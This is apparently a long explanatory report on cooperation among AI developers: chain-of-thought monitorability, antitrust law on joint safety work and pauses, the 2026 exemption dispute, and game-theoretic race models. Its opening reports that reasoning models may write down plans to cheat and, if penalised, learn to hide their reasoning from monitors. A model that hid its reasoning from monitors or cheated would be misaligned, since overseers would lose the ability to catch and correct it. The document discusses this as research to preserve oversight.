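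*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has authors at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and at universities, non-profits and the UK's AI Security Institute. A reasoning model that plans to cheat often writes the plan down before it answers, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch it. The authors call this opportunity fragile. More training could make the reasoning harder to read, and a model penalised for bad thoughts may learn to hide them. Future models might also reason without text. The authors ask developers to measure how easily a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model.

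DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the paper's authors, which gives the request weight inside their companies. But no company promised to keep its models' reasoning readable, and the companies worked separately on measuring it. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed one measure that October, and OpenAI published its own set of 13 tests in December. Comparing models across companies would also require the raw reasoning, which OpenAI hid from Anthropic when they tested each other's models. Developers hide this text partly because a rival could train on it.

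In 2017 DeepMind and OpenAI could easily share an experiment because it used simulated robots and old Atari games, which were of no use to either company's customers. Sharing is harder now that safety researchers study the companies' products.

### What stands in the way of a joint experiment

If two developers both suspected that a training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, each could train a new model twice, once with the method and once without, and their researchers could compare all four results. If the effect appeared at both companies, it would probably not be a quirk of one company's training.

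To look for the cause inside the models, the researchers need the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, but A could study B's weights without copying them. It could send researchers to B's offices, or send code for B to run on its own computers and get back only the results. Neither is technically difficult. ITPro reports that OpenAI already shows some outside evaluators versions of its models saved during training.

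Even these evaluators, who sell no competing product, work under tight limits, and a direct competitor would be unlikely to get better terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four teams seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' reprint of an NPR report. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

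Trade secrets become a problem once the results differ. If company A's model hides its reasoning and company B's does not, the cause may be the data each used or what each rewarded in training, which are what each company most wants to keep from the other. The partners could agree in advance on a short list of facts to disclose, but the list may omit the true cause. They could also bar the researchers involved from working on new capabilities for a year. That would protect the secrets better, but a company is unlikely to lend its best people on those terms.

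Both companies have to approve a joint paper, and either can insist on cuts. Developers review their researchers' work before publication for secrets, security risks and potential embarrassment, and this review has become stricter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. Staff also said that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on OpenAI, though someone close to the company denied that DeepMind blocks security research. In a joint paper, the results most likely to be cut are those that embarrass one partner, and outsiders often need these results most. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided giving each other a veto in 2025 by each publishing its own paper.

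Unequal contributions cause quarrels even between partners who trust each other. Suppose company A spends $10 million on two training runs and company B spends $2 million on two of its own, and both get the same findings. If the findings are worth $8 million to each company, A loses $2 million and B gains $6 million. Any payment from B to A of between $2 million and $6 million would make the project worthwhile for both. In practice, B's main contribution may be an idea or a gifted researcher, and the companies will disagree about what that is worth.

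International scientific projects have had the same difficulty. In the ITER fusion project, rival powers share the costs by building many of the parts themselves, so one member's delay can hold up the rest. ITER is nine years behind schedule, and private start-ups may overtake it.

The last obstacle is that a safety result can also make a product better. The 2017 method is the standard example. When OpenAI applied it to language models, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company that had helped a rival discover this would have greatly improved the rival's product.

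Some safety devices are easier to share than others. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. In AI, the closest equivalent is perhaps a program that monitors an agent for signs of sabotage, because it can work without making the agent more capable.

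### Which research can rivals share?

A result that makes every model more capable is a different problem from one that helps a single rival to catch up. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, treat these as separate risks and add two more. The Oxford-led team had states in mind, above all the United States and China. They asked of each area of research whether cooperation could:

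- advance the capabilities of AI in general;
- help one rival's capabilities more than the other's;
- reveal other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid;
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in a shared tool.

They then applied these four criteria to four areas in which cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps one rival more | Reveals other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
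|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification**: ways to confirm a claim about a model or data centre | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols**: common procedures and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure**: shared computing power and research software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations**: methods for testing capabilities and safety | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

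Verification suits joint research because the partners can decide beforehand what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI equivalent might confirm how much computing power a training run used without showing what the run was for. One partner could build a secret weakness into the checking system and use it to fake compliance. The partners can reduce this risk by developing the system in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

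Shared infrastructure is riskier, since a computing cluster meant for safety research can also train other models. Evaluations can be sensitive too. To find out the most a model can do, testers need methods for getting its best performance, and those methods are valuable in themselves. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. The danger depends on the subject, since testing whether a model states falsehoods reveals much less than testing whether it can attack a power station.

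The ratings are the team's own judgements, supported by argument and examples but not by measurement. They cover only risks, and Bucknall and colleagues explicitly leave benefits to later work, so a low risk rating doesn't mean a project is worth doing. Protocols are rated safest largely because they record what the partners already know, which also means the partners discover very little together. The four areas also leave out research on how to train safer models, which is probably the work developers would gain most from sharing and find hardest to share.

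For companies, I would expect some of the risks to change places — but the record gives a better test than guesswork. 

### Findings behind closed doors

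## What competition law allows

Developers that cooperate on safety are still competitors, and courts and regulators treat agreements between competitors with suspicion. Most safety cooperation is probably lawful in the United States, but agreements to hold back jointly are an exception. They have the least legal protection and would also require the largest sacrifice from developers.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

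Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies made an agreement, which need not be written, and that it restrained competition unreasonably. A company that decides on its own to slow development has made no agreement, so section 1 does not apply, even if the decision harms its customers.

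Some agreements are illegal outright, or "per se". They include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the court will not hear reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices, lowering quality or slowing innovation.
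2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by producing something neither could have made alone.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have had the same benefit with less harm.

Plaintiffs seldom get past the first step, so the court's choice of test often decides the case. Felstead also describes a "quick look" test between the two, for agreements whose harm is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.

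An agreement to produce less is dangerous because it works like an agreement on price. If oil companies jointly pump less, drivers pay more. With AI, the price might stay the same while customers get a worse product. Suppose three developers each charge $20 a month and each has a better model ready. A developer that held its model back alone would lose subscribers to the other two, so all three release. If they agree to wait six months, none of them loses subscribers to the others, and each customer pays $120 over that time for an older model.

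The Justice Department can prosecute such an agreement as a crime, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can bring civil cases. But private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits, and they can claim three times their loss. If the delay cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each, their loss over six months would be $60 million and the award $180 million. The subscribers could collect the full award from any one of the companies.

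Safety is a weak defence for agreements that restrict competition under US antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. It held that Congress had chosen competition, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. On that reasoning, AI developers that agreed to limit competition could lose an antitrust case even if they proved that their race risked a catastrophe.

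### The five forms in court

| Form | What a court would ask | Facts that help | Facts that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Could the recipient use this to predict or match the sender's commercial plans? | The message covers a flaw or an attack, and each recipient decides alone what to do about it. | It mentions prices, customers or release dates. |
| Policy coordination | Does the standard reduce a real danger, and does it shut anyone out? | Anyone affected can comment and appeal. Companies may do more than the standard asks. | The leaders write a rule that only they can afford, or promise not to outdo each other on safety. |
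| Cross-testing | Does the tester learn more than the test requires? | The models are already public, and the developer decides alone whether to change them. | Results from an unreleased model reach the tester's product staff, or the tester can block a release. |
| Joint safety research | Are the partners pooling resources to learn something, or ending a contest between them? | A written contract defines the question, and both remain free to do their own research. | Each partner drops a competing project, or side terms cover prices or customers. |
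| Joint restraint | Did the companies agree to supply less, or later? | A law required the pause, or each company decided on it alone. | They settled dates together, or each made its pause depend on the other's. |

Companies have misused safety standards against competitors before. In 1971 a small firm called Hydrolevel was winning customers with a new boiler safety device. An executive of the leading manufacturer was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted a professional engineering society's boiler safety code. He and the chairman had the society issue a letter casting doubt on Hydrolevel's device, and the manufacturer's salesmen used it to discourage buyers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. Nobody has shown anything similar in AI, but a standards body whose rules come from three leading developers would face the same temptation.

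The White House accord raises a milder version of this problem, because its signatories are to meet regularly to set standards. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, even though the accord covers safety controls and not speed. The President's signature would not protect the companies, because American courts accept an official's encouragement as a defence only when a statute provides for it.

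The legal risk of cross-testing grows with the access developers give to each other's models. The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic used only public models. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that the companies may have chosen this limit because they feared regulators, but this is a guess, and protecting trade secrets would explain the choice equally well.

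### A shared warning and an agreed delay

Suppose developer A tells developer B about a phrasing that defeats the safeguards on both companies' models, and B fixes its model. B's customers get a better product and neither company supplies less, so a plaintiff would have trouble showing harm to competition.

Now suppose A adds that it will hold back its next model until the flaw is fixed and says it hopes B will do the same, and B agrees. The technical information is the same, but two rivals have now agreed to delay their products. A court might rule that illegal without considering how serious the flaw was. If A had announced its delay publicly and B had decided independently what to do, there would probably be no agreement for a court to rule against.

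Regulators have some historical reason to be suspicious of joint delay. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to delay pollution controls, so that none of them would have to fit the equipment before the rest. The carmakers settled without a trial. A pause in AI would delay the dangerous product itself, rather than a safety improvement as the carmakers allegedly did, but a court that applied the outright ban would not consider that difference.

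Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that developers pause when any of them finds a dangerous capability. Felstead compares the legal risk of their scheme's four versions:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer pauses under public pressure, with no commitment to the others. The risk is low, because there is no agreement.
- **A pausing agreement.** The developers sign a contract to notify each other and pause together. The risk is considerable, since the contract restricts output on its face.
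- **A mutual auditor.** Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, and promises to pause if its own model or anyone else's fails the tests. This could work much like a joint restraint, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.
- **A legal requirement.** The government orders the pause, and compliance breaks no antitrust law.

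The argument for the mutual auditor relies on an analogy to sports leagues. Courts apply the rule of reason to leagues because teams cannot sell a match unless they agree on its rules. The analogy is weak for AI, since developers already sell models without agreeing on a pause.

Gan argues instead that a common limit on research would free computing power for serving customers, so developers might supply more of their current models while releasing new ones later. He therefore wants the law to distinguish limits on research from agreements on price or output, though he does not claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless. A judge may not accept this distinction. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, plaintiffs could challenge such a pact as an agreement to slow innovation as well as one to restrict output.

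### The research joint-venture statute

Joint research has its own statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers experiments, testing, and the collection and exchange of research information. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after companies complained that fear of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. Felstead expects the act to protect developers that jointly design attacks on models to find their weaknesses, or that exchange technical benchmarks. An experiment in which two developers each train a model with and without a suspect method would probably qualify too.

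Under the Act, a court must judge the venture by the rule of reason, even if the partners never told the government about it. The partners get more protection if they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, naming themselves and stating the venture's aims. Plaintiffs can then recover only their actual loss, so the $180 million award in the earlier example would fall to $60 million. Partners that win in court may also recover their legal fees. Notifying the agencies does not mean they have approved the venture, and they can still sue.

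The Act protects people "making or performing a contract", so an informal arrangement between researchers may get no protection. It also excludes agreements that divide markets or restrict the marketing or supply of a product, and exchanges of prices, costs or sales figures that the research does not reasonably require. If the experiment showed that a training method was dangerous, the Act would protect the partners in telling each other so, but not in promising to withhold models trained that way.

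Standards organisations have similar protection, but only if they work openly, balance the interests of those affected and allow appeals. An authority that three developers founded and controlled might not meet these conditions. Even if it did, the limit on damages would cover the authority but not the companies taking part, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could still face triple damages for what they did there.

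### Cybersecurity law, federal guidance and Europe

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further than the rule of reason. When companies share traces of cyberattacks or defences against them, it exempts the exchange from antitrust law. The exemption clearly suits a report that someone is using a model to break into computers. It probably doesn't cover a prompt that gets a model to help with a biological virus, because the danger is not to a computer system. The Act has also become unreliable. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, Congress revived it that November, and a later extension ran only to 30 September 2026. A developer relying on it would need to check whether Congress has renewed it since.

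The antitrust agencies had similarly said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. Stanley Woodward, who has been running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, alluded to the statement when he discussed AI safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The statement is a good model for sharing warnings about flaws, but, as Mondaq cautions, it does not settle whether developers may coordinate their pace or release dates.

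Companies have had no general guidance since December 2024, when the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Under those guidelines, the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful if the partners together held no more than 20 per cent of a market, or if at least three independent research efforts competed with theirs. The leading AI developers would have struggled to meet either condition. The agencies' more general promise to apply the rule of reason to restraints reasonably needed for a useful joint project could have helped them more. By the autumn of 2026, the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance.

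In European Union law, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including limits on technical development. Article 101(3) lifts the ban if an agreement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only necessary restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions and prove it if challenged. Under a 2023 regulation, they need not prove this for joint research if competing partners hold no more than 25 per cent of the market, unless they also agree to limit output. A joint experiment could well meet the four conditions. An agreed delay would have difficulty meeting the third, because the companies would have to show that no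 milder measure could have dealt with the danger. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

### Felstead's proposals

Felstead argued in 2025 that uncertainty about competition law deters cooperation more than the law itself does. He expects cross-testing, incident sharing and joint model-building to survive a legal challenge, but an investigation is expensive and damages a company's reputation even if the company is cleared. Bloomberg's report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limited what they told each other about model copying for fear of antitrust trouble supports his argument. There is little other public evidence that competition law has stopped a particular project.

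He proposes four remedies:

- Congress could amend the research joint-venture statute to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review.
- Congress could pass an exemption modelled on the cybersecurity statute. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that covers information and assistance for preventing, investigating or reducing a "frontier model risk". The agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.
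- The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

The new exemption suits warnings best, because it protects the exchange itself and leaves prices and release dates under the ordinary law. "Assistance" would need a tight definition, or companies might claim that a mutual promise to delay counts as assistance. The amendment for pauses goes further and is harder to write. Someone would have to decide whether the danger was real and when it had passed, and the companies with the best evidence would also have money at stake.

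A business review needs no new law, but it gives developers limited assurance. The department can later change its position, and its answer does not bind the states or private plaintiffs. The department can also decline to say what it would do, which Felstead thinks may have discouraged developers from asking. Woodward has since promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. In July Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), and a new head may not share Woodward's view.

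Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is another existing route, which Felstead leaves for later research. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that act under them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The power could in principle cover a pause, but only if the President wanted one.

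### The exemption dispute of September 2026

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that the government need not join the developers' talks but would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. He cited airlines as an industry whose members help each other on safety, Claims Journal reported.

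That same day the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, criticized companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson does not oppose collaboration as such, and he had dissented when the FTC withdrew its guidelines. Two leading antitrust officials of the Biden administration, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also thought existing law was sufficient. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

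Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they seem to have different activities in mind. Developers can probably discuss flaws, tests and safeguards without a waiver, but they may need one to agree on how fast to train. Only Congress can fully protect such an agreement, because an agency's promise not to sue does not bind private plaintiffs. The requests also seem to have become broader. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

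On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public exchange of 12 September, and that paid subscriptions will be worth less as a result. They do not object to any company slowing down on its own.

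The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone does not show a conspiracy, and the executives' replies did not set a date, duration or trigger for a slowdown. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law that would restrict them all. But an agreement doesn't require a signed contract, and private messages that filled in the missing terms could strengthen the plaintiffs' case. Even a suit that fails gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of development.

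The best answer to Amodei is that Congress could order a slowdown, which would require no exemption from competition law. Elected officials would then decide how long the slowdown lasted and whom it covered, and it would also bind competitors that refused to cooperate. By November, Amodei had come to favour a legal mandate. His supporters can reply that legislation is slow and that a temporary, supervised exemption could allow a slowdown until a law passed.

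Ferguson and Gomez have a stronger case against mandatory rules than against an exemption alone. If the leaders slowed down voluntarily, companies outside the agreement, such as Cohere, could catch up. Newcomers are at risk when the law makes everyone slow down or pay for expensive controls. Gan points out that if all developers keep to a common pace, they arrive in the same order, which would suit whoever is ahead.

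Costs can also entrench the leaders. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, or $200 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 1 per cent of it on such a contract, while one with $200 million would spend all of it. No proposal requires an audit on that scale, and lawmakers could match duties to a model's capabilities or a developer's size, or have a public body pay for the tests. This criticism is a good reason to examine how a standard allocates its costs, but it doesn't show that the leaders are insincere or that the standard is unnecessary.

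In August, Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious", citing releases almost every week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, customers have a lot to lose from an agreed delay, though the same pace worries Amodei.

Congress is considering a narrower measure, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. A source told Bloomberg in mid-September that the annual defence bill included the measure. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported more cautiously that senators "had secured" such an exemption earlier in the year. The bill was still under negotiation on 1 December, when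 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described attempts to add chip export controls to it. The exemption would protect the kind of warnings the Frontier Model Forum handles, but its reported terms don't cover an agreed slowdown.

### The FTC investigation

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the investigation concerns possible "unfair or deceptive acts" and harm to consumers, which are separate issues from the exemption dispute. The investigation had been under way for months, according to a New York Post report cited in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026), so it probably began before Amodei's request.

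The FTC enforces both competition and consumer protection law. In a competition case, it would examine what the companies agreed with each other. In a consumer protection case, it examines what each company told its customers and whether its products harmed them, so a developer can lose even if it has never communicated with a rival. The FTC opened a competition inquiry in 2024 into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Keith distinguishes the new investigation from that inquiry and adds that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

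By mid-October the FTC had sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing material, and statements about privacy, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A source said the agency also planned to question senior executives and send demands to other AI companies. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI at about the same time, also under consumer protection law. The subpoenas seem to be the latest public step in the FTC's investigation.

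This is not an antitrust case, but it could still discourage cooperation. If a company writes a candid account of a containment failure to warn a rival, an investigator can demand that document. An antitrust exemption would not change that, because it would protect the exchange between the companies, not what the document reveals about the sender.

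## Formal models of when sharing and joint work reduce risk

Competition law limits what developers may agree to do. Economists and political scientists have used formal models to study whether firms would keep such agreements, and whether keeping them would make a catastrophe less likely. In some models, sharing information or safety research puts everyone in more danger.

### How much trust a firm needs

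The five factors that Askell and colleagues name each change one term in their rule for cooperating, either a firm's trust in its partner (*p*) or one of the four payoffs (in CD, for example, the firm cooperates and its partner defects). Rearranging the rule shows what the firm is weighing:

*p* × (CC − DC) > (1 − *p*) × (DD − CD)

The left side is what the firm gains by cooperating with a partner that cooperates, and the right side is what it loses by cooperating with one that defects. Solving for *p* gives the least trust it needs:

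*p* > (DD − CD) / [(DD − CD) + (CC − DC)]

In an assurance game both differences are positive, so the threshold lies between 0 and 1. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to test each other's models, with CC = 10, DC = 8, DD = 4 and CD = 0. The threshold is 4 / (4 + 2), or 2/3. If they agree to test only released models, a developer whose partner breaks the deal loses less. If this raises CD to 2, the threshold falls to 2 / (2 + 2), or 1/2.

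| Factor | What changes | Example in cross-testing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | An evaluator working inside both companies confirms that the partner ran the tests it promised. | Still 2/3, but *p* is more likely to exceed it |
| Shared upside | CC rises from 10 to 12 | The partner's tests find faults that in-house tests miss. | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | CD rises from 0 to 2 | The companies test only released models. | 1/2 |
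| Low advantage | DC falls from 8 to 6 | The contract penalises a company that takes the results and gives none. | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | DD falls from 4 to 2 | Regulators promise stricter rules for everyone if voluntary testing fails. | 1/2 |

The last four thresholds are equal only because each payoff moved by exactly 2; larger changes would produce different thresholds. If CD rises to 4, the same as DD, a company loses nothing by going first and the threshold falls to zero, which no increase in CC can achieve. Lowering DD to 0 would also bring the threshold to zero, but it would leave both companies worse off if they still failed to cooperate. Reducing exposure, which raises CD, doesn't have this drawback, and that is a good argument for starting with modest exchanges.

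When two developers are nearly level, a little time saved can decide who leads, so DC rises and the threshold rises with it. The threshold reaches 1 at DC = 10. Above that, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which no amount of trust can solve.

The payoffs in the rule are what each firm believes them to be, so Askell and colleagues think that correcting mistaken beliefs can help, for instance when firms overestimate how much their interests conflict. They also point out that trust is self-reinforcing. If A visibly trusts B more, B has more reason to expect A to cooperate. After a betrayal, distrust builds in the same way.

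These models exclude games in which confidence in a partner makes a firm less willing to cooperate. Safety research may well be such a game, because a developer that expects its rival to solve a problem and publish the answer has less reason to pay for the same work.

### Research that leaks to rivals

Economists have studied this problem for ordinary industrial research. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), d'Aspremont and Jacquemin model two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first decides how much research to do to lower its production costs, then how much to sell. A fraction β of each firm's results leaks to the other without any agreement, where β ranges from 0 (nothing leaks) to 1 (everything does).

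In this model, a firm gains twice as much profit from a fall in its own costs as it loses from an equal fall in its rival's costs, so the two effects can be counted as +2 and −1. When a firm's research lowers its own costs by one unit, some of the benefit leaks and lowers its rival's costs by β. The research is therefore worth 2 − β to the firm. It is worth 2β − 1 to the rival, which gains 2β from the leak but loses 1 because its competitor's costs have fallen. Together, the two firms gain 1 + β.

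When firms set their research budgets separately, their incentive to do research scales with 2 − β, where β is the share of each firm's results that leaks to the other. When they set budgets jointly, it scales with 1 + β, which is larger only if β exceeds 1/2. Joint budgets therefore produce more research when most results leak, because each firm counts the benefits to its partner that it would otherwise ignore. When few results leak, joint budgets produce less, because much of each firm's research serves to take customers from the other and the partners agree to cut back on it.

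Kamien, Muller and Zang extended the comparison in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992). Their firms can share all their results, coordinate their spending, do both or do neither. In the simple two-firm case with leakage of 1/4, the incentives to do research are:

| | Each firm sets its own budget | The firms set budgets jointly |
|---|---|---|
| **Results leak as before** | 2 − β = 1.75 | 1 + β = 1.25 |
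| **The firms share all results** | 1 | 2 |

Of the four arrangements, sharing results while setting budgets separately gives firms the weakest incentive to invest in research, and sharing results and setting budgets jointly gives the strongest. When firms only share results, each firm's rival gets every improvement the firm pays for, so research no longer gives it an advantage. Each firm also benefits as much from a dollar its partner spends as from a dollar of its own, so it can cut its budget and wait for the other's results.

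The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is closest to the bottom left cell, because members exchange findings but each decides alone how much testing to do. Taken literally, the model predicts that the agreement makes members test less.

Safety research differs from research on production costs in ways that change this prediction. Most importantly, if an accident at one developer damages the whole industry, a firm benefits when its rival becomes safer. Suppose each firm counts its rival's improvement as +1 instead of −1. With leakage of 1/4, an improvement is worth 2.25 to a firm that keeps its results to itself and 3 to one that shares everything, so sharing now strengthens the incentive to do the research. The partners will still do too little, because each firm counts only 3 of the 6 that an improvement is worth to them together. Even if both are willing to share results,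 each would rather the other paid for the research.

A cut in costs also raises a firm's profit in any market, whereas extra safety does so only if customers, courts or regulators notice it. Where they do not, the +2 shrinks and the firm does little research with or without an agreement. Some safety findings also make models more capable, as the 2017 work on human preferences did, and for those the −1 applies again. Finally, the firms in these models keep the benefit of lower costs, but AI developers can use a safety improvement to go faster.

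### When information or safety research raises risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of this danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. The teams may dislike each other, and at the extreme a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

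For example, two fully informed teams might compete in that harshest case with the leader ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.3, and it would, because it prefers a 70 per cent risk of disaster to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.2, where the follower could not overtake it even with no safety at all. That leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the chance is 20 per cent.

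If both capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between them is 1/3, so the average risk is 67 per cent when the teams can see both capabilities. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 1/2 and the risk is 50 per cent. In this case, openness about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which is relevant to the Forum's agreement because it covers dangerous capabilities.

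The result depends heavily on the rule that the slightest lead wins everything. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race in which a small lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Rivals then compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. A developer deciding whether to disclose its progress would therefore need to know how much being first is worth, which the companies dispute.

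Trager and four co-authors have also modelled how firms respond to better safety techniques. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a safety breakthrough in their model makes a system of any given capability safer, but it also encourages firms to build a more capable and riskier one, because extra capability now adds less danger. Economists call this second effect risk compensation, and the usual example is drivers who speed up because they wear a seatbelt. Seatbelts still save lives, but competition between firms makes risk compensation stronger and can cancel a safety gain completely.

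Suppose developers jointly produce a monitor that cuts the chance of a serious accident from 10 to 5 per cent. They may then give their agents more freedom, knowing that their rivals will do the same, until the risk is back at 10 per cent. Careless firms already operate at the limit of what they can build, so they cannot offset a safety gain this way, and every gain reduces their risk. For fairly careful firms, a small gain may not reduce risk at all, and only a large one is sure to. In the model, a safety gain can even raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation calls this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions.

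In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft about races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that greater hostility between competitors never lowers the risk of disaster. But it does make a given safety insight more likely to reduce risk, because bitter rivals are already taking most of the risks they can. They also find that a laggard is most dangerous when it is hostile and close enough to win by cutting corners. In that case, letting it catch up can make the race safer.

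An experiment gives some support to this worry about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind whose risks built up. Falling behind drove the unsafe choices. The players decided without investors, engineers or lawyers, so the result is better evidence about human impulses than about how a company decides.

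Sharing might keep a laggard out of the race. In the draft *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader that shares some of its discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue the dangerous technology. They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states receive help with civilian nuclear power and give up nuclear weapons. Cash payments fail in the model because a leader that is far enough ahead has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard foresees this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to rejoin the race, so the leader has to keep sharing. When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

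States can make such a bargain openly. Between companies it would look like an illegal agreement to divide the market.

### Two firms that could pace themselves

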